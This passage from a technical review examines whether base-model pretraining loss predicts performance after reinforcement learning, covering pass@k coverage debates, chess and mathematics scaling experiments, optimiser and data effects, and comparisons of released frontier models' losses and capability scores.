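Longer training alone doesn't guarantee a substantial improvement. Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

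They explain this with simple arithmetic. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8 and its pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is almost exactly 1. Most updates in ordinary RL come from problems like this, where more training can't raise pass@256 any further but can still take probability away from solutions to other problems.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues then followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some of these became solvable during ordinary RL, but the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems, so total pass@256 fell. A fall in the total therefore doesn't prove that RL added nothing. It is hard to know how many of the newly solved problems were beyond the base model, because a model with a 0.1% success rate on a problem has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

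Training only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. With no correct answers to reward, this training only made the sampled wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for other answers. The result shows that RL can widen the range of problems a model solves, but it also fits the view that RL redistributes probability among answers the base model could already give.

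Their full method, which ignores problems the model already solves fairly often, matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, from 53.3% to 63.3%, though that is only 3 problems out of 30. SELF similarly trains only on problems where the model's most probable answer is wrong, and it adds a penalty for making the base model's answers less likely. The usual fall in pass@k therefore seems to come from common training methods, and developers can avoid it.

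### Experiments that change the starting probability

The studies above start RL from an unmodified base model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* describes experiments that first change how likely the model is to produce a particular target. In one experiment, the target was a line from a film, and the model received a reward only if it produced the line exactly.

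| Model | Probability before RL | Probability after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |

When the researchers first used fine-tuning to raise the starting probability to between 8% and 43%, all four models ended above 92%. When they used it to lower that probability to zero, none learned the line, as the theory of coverage predicts.

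A more informative reward can make up for a low starting probability. With a reward for getting closer to the line, Qwen3-1.7B went from about 0.5% to nearly 50%. The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem, which it initially solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the correct answer raised this to 10.2%. Giving partial credit for each of five steps towards the solution raised it to 92.2%, and the model found solutions the researchers hadn't had in mind.

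The paper presents this as evidence against Yue and colleagues' view that RL cannot go beyond the base model. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that solves a problem 3.9% of the time has a pass@256 of more than 99.9%, so Yue and colleagues would already count the problem as solvable. When fine-tuning had first reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, even partial credit didn't restore it, although the model learned some of the steps. Partial credit also requires knowing the solution's steps in advance, which is much harder for thousands of problems than for one.

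These experiments suggest that RL with right-or-wrong rewards mostly increases how often a model gives answers it could already produce, and that better choices of problems and rewards can do the same for answers too rare to appear in a few hundred samples. A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability, so there is no sharp line between a very rare answer and an impossible one, and the disagreement is partly about how many attempts to allow. The experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters and mostly short training runs, so they don't establish what larger models can gain from longer training.

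### What the dispute means for claim B

If RL only makes existing answers more frequent, the base model's pass@k sets a rough ceiling on what RL can achieve. Pretraining loss would then predict the result of RL only to the extent that it reflects how often the base model produces correct answers. RL can also fall well short of the ceiling. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and with each one the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256.

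If RL can add capability, the base model determines less of the outcome, and the choice of rewards and problems matters more. Training on another model's reasoning matters too. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. The base model's pretraining loss doesn't reflect that gain either.

Neither answer makes the interesting version of claim B true. The base model with the lowest loss might still perform best after reinforcement learning, as Shen and colleagues' chess experiments suggest. With the film quote, the largest and newest of the four models was the only one that learned nothing, which shows how the ranking could fail. But reciting one sentence is an unusually narrow skill, and lower loss is more likely to go with a higher starting probability for a skill as broad as mathematics.

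### Why pass@1 matters even if pass@k stays flat

Even if RL only made the model more likely to give correct answers that the base model could already produce, it would still make a large difference in practice, because users of a deployed model usually see one answer. To benefit from a high pass@256, they would have to generate 256 answers and recognise the right one.

The difference grows when a task has several steps. Suppose a task needs five steps in a row, and a model gets each one right 15.6% of the time, the rate at which R1-Zero's base model solved AIME problems. It would complete the task about once in 11,000 attempts. At R1-Zero's final rate of 77.9%, it would succeed 29% of the time. Someone who measured only pass@k on single steps could miss this change completely.

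For capability monitoring, pass@1 matters more when a user can't easily check the result. Someone who follows a model's instructions for a dangerous laboratory procedure may discover a mistake only after weeks of work, so a model that is right once in a hundred attempts is of little use to them. Someone looking for a way to break into a computer system can test each suggestion immediately, so they could keep sampling from the base model. RL would mainly reduce the number of attempts they need, from about six to just over one at R1-Zero's rates.

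## Experiments that compare many pretraining checkpoints after reinforcement learning

A direct test of claim B needs many base models with different pretraining losses, all trained with the same RL recipe. Training dozens of large language models this way would cost more than most researchers can afford. Shen and colleagues used chess instead, because a model with only 20 million parameters can solve some chess puzzles and a program can check every move.

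### The chess experiments

The pretraining corpus was 54 billion tokens of blitz and rapid chess games that people played on Lichess in 2022. Each move takes four tokens (the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches and a marker for special cases such as check), and the vocabulary has only 81 tokens. The team pretrained models of ten sizes on 200 million to 52 billion tokens and measured each model's loss on games it had not seen.

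They ran RL on 36 base models, which covered four of these sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters) and varied in the amount of pretraining. All 36 went through the same SFT on reasoning traces, then 1,000 to 5,000 steps of GRPO on puzzles.

The test puzzles come in five levels of difficulty. The main analysis uses the third and fourth levels because the larger models quickly approached their maximum score on the easiest puzzles and hardly any model solved the hardest ones. Runs with more RL score higher, so comparing final scores would be unfair. Shen and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line to each run's pass@1 against the logarithm of its RL compute, and compared all the runs at the same RL compute.

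The rank correlation between pretraining loss and pass@1 was −0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs (arithmetic operations) of RL and −0.99 at 10²⁰. So base models with lower loss almost always did better after the same amount of RL. In this setting, the interesting version of claim B is false.

The link between pretraining loss and pass@1 became tighter as RL went on. A curve fitted to pretraining loss explained 70% of the variation in pass@1 just after SFT, and 98% after 10²⁰ FLOPs of RL. Perhaps SFT adds noise, for instance in how well each model picks up the format of the reasoning traces, and RL then removes it.

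The correlation of −0.99 at 10²⁰ FLOPs depends partly on extrapolation, though. With the settings Shen and colleagues report, even 5,000 steps of RL on a 20-million-parameter model use less than 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so the small models' scores at 10²⁰ come from extending the fitted lines. Models with more pretraining also have steeper lines, so extending them widens the gaps between the models' scores. This may make the correlation look somewhat stronger than it is, but it was already strong at much lower levels of compute.

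### A joint law for pretraining and RL

Shen and colleagues combined their results into one formula:

R(C_RL, N, T) = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref).

R is pass@1 after RL, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL is the compute spent on RL. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute, 10²⁰ FLOPs. f gives pass@1 at C_ref, and g gives the increase in pass@1 for every tenfold increase in RL compute.

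The formula simplifies an S-shaped curve from earlier work, in which the score rises slowly, then faster, then levels off at a ceiling. Most of the chess runs ended well before the ceiling, so Shen and colleagues replaced the curve with its tangent, a straight line that stays close to the curve over the range they measured. The formula can't be right far outside that range, because a straight line would eventually predict scores above 100%.

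The best fit for f was 0.031 + 129.85 exp(−12.85 L). The table shows this fit at three values of the loss, along with the team's separate fit for scores before RL.

| Pretraining loss | pass@1 after SFT | pass@1 after 10²⁰ FLOPs of RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4% | 9% |
| 0.55 | 6% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% |

Each further cut in loss raises the score after RL by more than the last. The first cut of 0.05 adds 5 percentage points, and the second adds 10.

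The slope g, which is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, depends mostly on the number of pretraining tokens, T. The correlation between g and the logarithm of T is 0.84. A tenfold increase in pretraining tokens raises g by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, while a tenfold increase in model size raises it by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

Even in these experiments, the formula for the final score includes RL compute as well as loss. Suppose a base model has a loss of 0.50 and gains 5 points from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It would score 24% after 10²⁰ FLOPs of RL but only 14% after 10¹⁸. A worse base model, with a loss of 0.52, would score 19% after 10²⁰ FLOPs, so someone who compared only the losses could pick the wrong model.

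To test how well the law predicts new runs, the team left out one run at a time, refitted the law to the other 35 and predicted the result of the run they had left out. The typical error was 1.0 percentage point when they used the run's measured loss, and 1.9 points when they first predicted the loss from the model's size and number of tokens.

Predicting the scores of the largest models was harder. When the team left out every run with 680 million parameters, the typical error was 4.8 points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 points when they left out one of the smaller sizes. Leaving out the largest size is the most relevant test for a developer who wants to forecast a model larger than any it has trained, and a 4.8-point error is large when many of the scores are below 25%.

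The law also predicts the level of a run's scores better than it predicts how they change during RL. When it used predicted losses, its curve for the median left-out run fitted worse than a flat line at that run's average. Shen and colleagues attribute this to runs whose scores barely changed, where even a small error is large relative to the change.

Only the 20-million-parameter runs lasted long enough to show where their scores would level off with more RL. The estimated ceilings of these ten runs ranged from 12% to 47%, and pretraining loss explained 90% of the variation. Lower loss therefore seems to raise the highest score RL can reach, as well as the scores along the way, but ten very small models are weak evidence for this.

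### Pass@16 and unlikely moves

RL raised pass@1 across all the runs. Pass@16 also rose in the smallest models, but in the larger ones it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Using the same compute for more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than RL did.

Before RL, pretraining loss predicted pass@16 about as well as it predicted pass@1, with rank correlations of −0.95 and −0.93. Models with lower loss therefore tended to have better coverage. In theory a model can have low loss and poor coverage, but that was less likely here because all the models learned from the same games.

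Shen and colleagues also tracked the probabilities of individual moves in a 50-million-parameter model. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted correct moves that had started with a probability below 5% into the model's top three choices, but it also reinforced wrong moves that the model already favoured.

They interpret the rise of unlikely moves as evidence that RL does more than make likely moves more likely. The strength of that evidence depends on how unlikely the moves were. A move with a probability of 4% has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples, so Yue and colleagues, who gave base models hundreds of attempts, would say that the model could already find it. Some of the moves were probably much rarer, and those would be better evidence of a new ability.

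### The same test in mathematics

Loss could be more informative for chess models than for language models, because chess has a tiny vocabulary and almost everything that helps a model predict good players' moves also helps it solve puzzles. Much of web text, by contrast, has nothing to do with mathematics.

To test whether the pattern carries over, Shen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with the OLMo 2 architecture on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from a collection of mathematical web pages. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens and trained each for another 5 billion tokens while lowering its learning rate (the size of the training updates) to zero. They then gave each checkpoint the same SFT and up to 3,000 steps of RL on mathematics problems.

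As in chess, checkpoints with lower loss scored higher after RL, the relationship became tighter as RL compute grew, and checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster.

However, all 14 checkpoints come from one training run of one model. Loss falls steadily during a run, so ranking the checkpoints by number of training tokens would give much the same order as ranking them by loss. The experiment shows that more pretraining helped RL, but not that loss predicts the results of RL any better than the number of training tokens does. The chess experiments are better evidence on this point because they include models of different sizes.

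### When longer pretraining makes a model worse after tuning

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a case in which more pretraining improved the base model but lowered its performance after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. The base model kept improving on benchmarks up to its last checkpoint, at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, though, that checkpoint did up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks than the checkpoint at 2.3 trillion tokens. Its scores matched those of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

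Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more fragile. In smaller experiments, they added random noise of a fixed size to models' weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate also raised perplexity more in models that had trained longer.

If extra pretraining lowers the base model's loss by 0.05 nats but increases the damage from fine-tuning from 0.10 to 0.20 nats, the tuned model ends up 0.05 nats worse than it would have been with less pretraining. A smaller learning rate reduces the damage, but the model also learns less from the fine-tuning data.

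This contradicts the results of Shen and colleagues less than it may seem to:

- The effect appeared in OLMo-1B beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens. The mathematics model stopped at 200 billion, less than a tenth as many.
- A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens.
- Springer and colleagues used SFT and left RL for future work. In the experiments of Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, RL damaged a model's other skills less than SFT did, so a fragile model might cope better with RL.

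The clearest case of a later checkpoint doing worse after RL comes from robot control. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) reports that a checkpoint from earlier in pretraining reached a higher success rate after RL than the final checkpoint did, given the same amount of practice. Before RL, the earlier checkpoint was more likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. The paper attributes this to overfitting because the later checkpoint had lower loss on its training data but higher loss on some new data. Language models are usually trained on most of their pretraining text only a few times, so they have less opportunity to overfit in this way.

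### Pretraining length and model size in EvoLM

The *EvoLM* study by Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) is much closer to the mathematics experiment. They trained more than 100 models with up to 4 billion parameters from scratch and took many of them through every stage of training. They pretrained the models on educational web pages. The models in the table then trained on another 50 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, followed by SFT and RL (PPO with a reward for correct answers). The scores are percentages after RL, and the last two columns cover other kinds of reasoning, such as predicting what a piece of code does. The single answers come from greedy decoding.

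| Model | Pretraining tokens | Mathematics, one answer | Mathematics, pass@16 | Other reasoning, one answer | Other reasoning, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 80 billion | 18.0 | 45.4 | 27.5 | 65.3 |
| 1B | 160 billion | 17.5 | 45.1 | 28.2 | 64.9 |
| 1B | 320 billion | 20.1 | 49.0 | 28.3 | 62.6 |
| 4B | 80 billion | 15.7 | 43.0 | 28.2 | 60.2 |
| 4B | 160 billion | 27.8 | 58.4 | 29.6 | 66.2 |

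Qi and colleagues conclude that gains from pretraining level off at around 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, and that further pretraining can do harm. The evidence for harm after RL is weak, because the 1-billion-parameter model with the most pretraining has the best mathematics scores of the three, and its only real decline is 2.7 points on pass@16 for non-mathematical reasoning.

The levelling off isn't evidence against pretraining loss as a predictor either. The 1-billion-parameter base models gained about 6 points on language benchmarks between 20 and 80 billion pretraining tokens, but less than one point between 80 and 160 billion. Shen and colleagues point out that if the base model hardly improves, one would expect the same of the RL-trained model.

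With 80 billion pretraining tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model did worse on mathematics than the 1-billion-parameter model, before and after RL. Qi and colleagues report accuracy instead of loss for their base models, but a model four times as large would normally have lower loss on the same text. If so, the model with lower loss was worse at mathematics, even though the two models shared the same data and recipe.

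The larger model's score then rose from 15.7% to 27.8% when the pretraining data doubled. This surprisingly large gain suggests that something specific went wrong in the 80-billion-token run. One poor run is weak evidence against a pattern that held across 36 chess models, but it shows that a single comparison can be misleading.

Researchers often save money by taking checkpoints from the middle of one long run instead of training a separate model to completion for each length. Qi and colleagues also found that such a checkpoint can do much worse after SFT than a completed model with almost the same benchmark score. A completed 40-billion-token run and a checkpoint taken at 40 billion tokens from a longer run averaged 49.4% and 49.1% on language benchmarks. After the same SFT, the completed model's pass@16 on the easiest problems from the MATH benchmark was 18.0%, and the checkpoint's was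 9.4%.

The difference is probably due to the learning rate, which had not come down in the longer run. Springer and colleagues' OLMo-1B checkpoints have the same problem, since each had a different learning rate. But the fragility also appeared in their smaller experiments, where they lowered every model's learning rate to zero.

### Checkpoints with the same loss but different generalisation

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that two late checkpoints from one run aren't interchangeable, even when their losses are nearly equal. The paper tested the published checkpoints of OLMo 3 on simple questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In one test, the prompt contains sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by a sum whose answer is 8. A model that only continues the pattern outputs 4.

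On this test, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Loss and ordinary benchmark scores looked stable throughout. The swings don't seem to come from noisy training updates, because a single further update hardly changed the model's answers.

Wen and colleagues then picked two checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. They trained both on mathematics and tested them on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% and the later one 29.8%.

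The mathematics training here was SFT, on the grounds that SFT with good reasoning examples can generalise as well as RL. The two checkpoints were also chosen as extremes, so the typical difference between neighbouring checkpoints is probably smaller. The reversal was in transfer to a new subject, while performance on the kind of task used in training kept improving with more pretraining. Shen and colleagues tested their models only on problems similar to those in the RL training, so both results could be right.

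Random variation can matter even more in small models. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. About 5% of the runs generalised well after fine-tuning. Ten measurements of the pretrained model, including its final loss, did little to identify those runs. If all the runs ended with nearly the same loss, we would expect the loss to be of little use in telling them apart.

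### Changing the data, the objective or the optimiser

The experiments so far compare models with the same pretraining data. Changing that data can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text but a better starting point for RL.

In EvoLM, the more extra training on mathematics a base model received, the lower its accuracy on general language benchmarks. Mathematics scores after SFT and RL rose over the same range, levelling off after about 32 billion tokens. Without any extra mathematics, RL sometimes left the model worse than SFT alone. Ranking these models by how well they handled general text would have roughly reversed their order by final mathematics score.

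Loss on mathematical text would probably have predicted performance after RL much better. Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that among base models, the link between compression and test scores was much weaker when the text didn't match the skill being tested. The same seems likely to hold after RL, though EvoLM doesn't test it.

In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, with different training objectives and data, and tried to predict which of two versions would do better after SFT. On commonsense reasoning, predictions based on perplexity were wrong 69.4% of the time, compared with 31.3% for their best alternative measure.

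Perplexity was informative here, but the model with the higher perplexity was usually the better choice. Always choosing that model would have been wrong 30.6% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss and about the same as for the best alternative. The mix of training objectives may explain this. A model that spends part of its training on a different task, such as filling in missing passages, will tend to be worse at predicting the next token, but it may learn other things that are useful after fine-tuning. A developer who uses only ordinary next-token training wouldn't face this particular problem.

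The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, can also reverse the order. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared the standard optimiser, AdamW, with a newer one, Muon. They pretrained models of 30 to 600 million parameters on the same web text in nearly 600 runs, then did 29,000 fine-tuning runs. They measured each fine-tuned model's loss on the new task and on web text like that used in pretraining. A higher loss on the web text counts as more forgetting.

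Muon always gave a lower pretraining loss than AdamW. With little pretraining data, the Muon models were also better after fine-tuning. With more data, the AdamW models learned the new task better and forgot less. When the new task was mathematics, AdamW became the better choice at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter for models with 30 million parameters, and at only 10 for models with 600 million, the largest size tested. A common guideline for pretraining is about 20 tokens per parameter, so at the largest size Muon was already the worse choice with an ordinary amount of data.

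Li, Gai and colleagues suggest that models trained with Muon and AdamW differ in how easily fine-tuning disrupts their predictions. They take the gap between the correct token's logit and the average wrong logit, and divide it by the standard deviation of the wrong logits. A gap of 10 gives a ratio of 5 if the standard deviation is 2, but only 2.5 if it is 4. When the ratio is lower, a small disturbance is more likely to push a wrong token above the correct one. The Muon models had the higher ratio when data was scarce, and the AdamW models had it when data was plentiful.

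None of these 29,000 runs used RL. The weight decay experiments described earlier found a milder version of the same problem.

### When RL starts and what comes before it

A developer can also choose when to stop pretraining and start RL. In the chess experiments, stopping early left more compute for RL but meant that RL started from a weaker model. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for RL was about 5% when the total budget was small, and rose to 32% as the budget grew. A weak base model gained so little from RL that it was better to keep pretraining it.

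Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied RL directly to checkpoints from early in pretraining. Checkpoints with higher pass@k before RL generally had higher pass@k after it. This fits the theory of coverage.

The effect of RL also depended on whether SFT came first. On GSM8K, RL applied directly to a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When Bansal and colleagues used SFT first, RL mainly sharpened the distribution SFT produced. SFT also lowered average scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 percentage points, while direct RL left them almost unchanged. Both recipes start from the same checkpoint, so its pretraining loss can't predict the difference between them.

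Shen and colleagues cite two other studies that change what a model learns before RL. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter and colleagues, 2025) moves reasoning data into pretraining, and Zhang and colleagues (2025) study how the gains from RL depend on task difficulty and on how much room for improvement pretraining leaves. A better base model that has already learned most of what RL could teach it might gain less from RL and still finish with a higher score, so predicting the final score is a different problem from predicting the gain.

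Developers can also make a base model look better in ways that don't help later training. *No Second Run* (2026), which describes the pretraining of a 30-billion-parameter model on 11.8 trillion tokens, warns that adding SFT data too early can raise current benchmark scores but harm later training. It also reports that the ranking of models by base-model scores didn't hold after tuning, so the developers judged checkpoints by what they could do after a small amount of SFT. This evidence concerns benchmark scores, not loss, but adding SFT data early could also lower the loss on any validation text that resembles that data.

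### Whether fixed data and a fixed recipe explain the disagreement

One way to reconcile these results is to suppose that pretraining loss ranks models correctly only when they share the same data, recipe and RL budget. The table sorts the studies by what they varied.

| Study | What varied in pretraining | Later training | Did lower loss go with a better final model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, chess | Model size, number of tokens | SFT and RL | Yes, almost without exception |
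| Shen and colleagues, mathematics | Number of tokens | SFT and RL | Yes |
| Qi and colleagues, web text | Model size, number of tokens | SFT and RL | Mostly, judging by benchmarks instead of loss |
| Springer and colleagues | Number of tokens | SFT | Not for OLMo-1B beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens |
| Wen and colleagues | Number of tokens | SFT | Not on a new subject |
| *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* | Random seed | Fine-tuning | Loss said little |
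| Qi and colleagues, added mathematics | Data | SFT and RL | No, judging by general benchmarks instead of loss |
| Zeng and colleagues | Objective and data | SFT | No, often the reverse |
| Li, Gai and colleagues | Optimiser, model size, number of tokens | Fine-tuning | Not with enough pretraining data |

The last three rows support the idea that loss fails to predict capability when the data or recipe changes. The chess law supports the part about RL budgets, since the same base model gets different scores with different amounts of RL.

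The pretraining recipe seems to matter more after tuning than before it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites earlier work showing that base models with the same loss have the same capabilities as long as the pretraining data stays fixed, even if their size, architecture, tokeniser or training settings differ. The comparison of Muon and AdamW suggests that this doesn't hold for tuned models. *Small-Scale Experiments* discusses what a base model can do before tuning, but the result of fine-tuning also depends on how well the model withstands changes to its weights.

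But loss also failed as a predictor in some studies that kept the data and recipe fixed, so the idea isn't quite right. These exceptions suggest that the models also shouldn't be heavily overtrained for their size, the final test should resemble the tasks used in RL, and the differences in loss should be large enough to matter. Under the chess law, for example, two models with losses near 0.60 must differ by about 0.013 nats for their predicted scores to differ by one percentage point, which is the law's typical error.

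Most of the exceptions with fixed data and a fixed recipe come from SFT. The only one from RL on language models is EvoLM's odd result for its 4-billion-parameter model. This could mean that RL preserves the order of base models better than SFT does. It could also just reflect how few RL experiments of this kind there are, since running SFT on dozens of checkpoints takes much less compute than running RL on them.

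*The Magic Correlations* found that even with SFT, how well rankings from pretraining persisted varied widely between types of capability, benchmarks and model sizes. It compares accuracy and confidence instead of loss, but there is little reason to expect loss to be more consistent.

So claim B is probably false for a developer who scales up one recipe on one kind of data and tests the result on the skills that RL trained. For that developer, loss should be a useful predictor of performance after RL, though less accurate when the new model is much larger than the old ones. Claim B is much more plausible for base models from different developers, which differ in data, optimiser and training length.

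## Comparisons of released frontier models

The experiments that applied one RL recipe to many base models mostly used models with at most a few billion parameters. Capability monitoring mainly concerns much more powerful systems, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies change several things between releases, including the base model, post-training and answer length, and they disclose few details. Comparing their models can show that capability rose while pretraining loss stayed the same, but it is weak evidence of what caused the rise.

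### GPT-4o, o1 and o3

In 2025, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o with o1-high, the company's o1 reasoning model set to reason at length before answering. GPT-4o scored 48% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 50% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, while o1-high scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks o1's extra training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and that the same compute would have achieved almost nothing if used for more pretraining. The compute figure is uncertain, and Epoch AI's claim that the two models share a base model is only its best guess.

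Outsiders couldn't check that guess against pretraining losses at the time, because AI companies rarely published them. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

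Kaplan also compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The table gives his figures for four OpenAI models, as reported by the Chinese news site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | No |
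| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | No |

GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, as you would expect if they share a base model, although two different base models could also match by chance. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 is large. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch's own scores for o1 and o3 are 142.7 and 147.1, so the pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic's version of the index.

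Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to RL. That is probably right, but the losses show only that the gain came from something other than better text prediction. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, for example, have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Only 3.7 is a reasoning model, so the 3-point gain from 3.5 to 3.6 probably came from other changes in post-training.

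### What GPT-4.5 gained from more pretraining

With GPT-4.5, OpenAI scaled up pretraining instead, by about tenfold according to Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). The model's loss is clearly the lowest of the four in the table, but its index score is 5.5 points below o1's and 12 points below o3's. Ranking the models by loss would therefore wrongly identify GPT-4.5 as the most capable.

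Of the two models without reasoning training, though, the one with lower loss scores 10 points higher. This fits the chess and mathematics experiments, in which loss ranked models well when their later training was similar. But this is only one pair of models, and their post-training surely differed too.

Comparing GPT-4o with o1 also gives a rough check of Epoch AI's claim about the best use of compute. Suppose each tenfold increase in pretraining adds 10 points. Then 10% more pretraining adds 10 × log₁₀ 1.1, or about 0.4 points. o1 scores 15.5 points more than GPT-4o. Even if these assumptions are off by a factor of several, RL was the better use of a small amount of extra compute.

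A single index score can't show which skills improved, and Ord's estimates of how little information RL provides per token suggest that this matters. Late in pretraining, a model gets roughly 3 bits of new information from each token. In RL with right-or-wrong rewards, it gets at most one bit from each complete answer. For a 10,000-token answer, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. Ord acknowledges that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, that partial credit can provide more information, and that knowing whether an answer succeeded may be more useful than knowing the exact wording of a web comment.

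Ord suggests that RL succeeds despite this because it teaches a narrow range of skills in depth, while pretraining teaches a little about everything. If so, o3's advantage over GPT-4.5 should be greatest in mathematics and programming, and it could shrink or disappear on questions about obscure facts. An index built largely from the kinds of tasks companies use for RL would then exaggerate o3's overall advantage. The index scores can't test this hypothesis.

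### Separating RL from longer answers

Reasoning models also write far more before they answer, which uses more compute on every run. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) argues that most of the gain from the first reasoning models came from this extra compute. In its example, RL noticeably improved the model at a fixed reasoning length, but reasoning about 30 times as long improved it much more.

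The estimated effect of RL depends on how one separates it from the effect of longer answers, because a model may need RL before it can make good use of a long answer. The table illustrates the problem with invented accuracies.

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20% | 22% |
| After RL | 30% | 80% |

Applying RL first and then lengthening the reasoning would credit RL with 10 points and length with 50, while the reverse order would credit length with 2 points and RL with 58. Both splits are valid because most of the gain requires both changes. Ord writes that RL unlocked the productive use of longer reasoning, so his result doesn't mean that GPT-4o could have matched o1 just by writing more.

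Epoch AI's comparison changes both the training and the output length, so the 29-point gain on GPQA Diamond doesn't measure the effect of RL alone. Tools can also raise scores without any change in training. Epoch AI shows o3 doing significantly better with tools than without them.

### The price of more RL

Ord also argues that RL improves scores slowly for the compute it uses. He relies on a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition. Accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much RL compute, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase. With 100 times as much run-time compute, it rose from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase.

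At that rate, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% takes 3.6 tenfold increases in RL compute (60/16.5). Ord rounds this to four, which means 10,000 times as much RL compute for the same gain that 100 times as much run-time compute provides. OpenAI's chart for o3 fits this estimate, since accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases.

RL was still worth scaling at first because it used so little compute. If RL compute grows from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total training compute rises by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimates that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times as much RL compute. This figure combines several rough estimates, so it could easily be off by a large factor.

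In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord for Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain accepts that RL's gains come largely through longer outputs but disputes how much Ord can infer about the compute RL needs. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and Ord estimated the slopes from a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one study at a much smaller scale, an improved RL method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as GRPO did. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of total training compute.

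The reply also argues that the cost of running models at a given level of capability falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total price fell only by a factor of about 3 in eight months, or about 5 a year. Epoch AI estimates that, overall, the cost of a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, though it warns that benchmarks may overstate the capability of small models trained to imitate larger ones.

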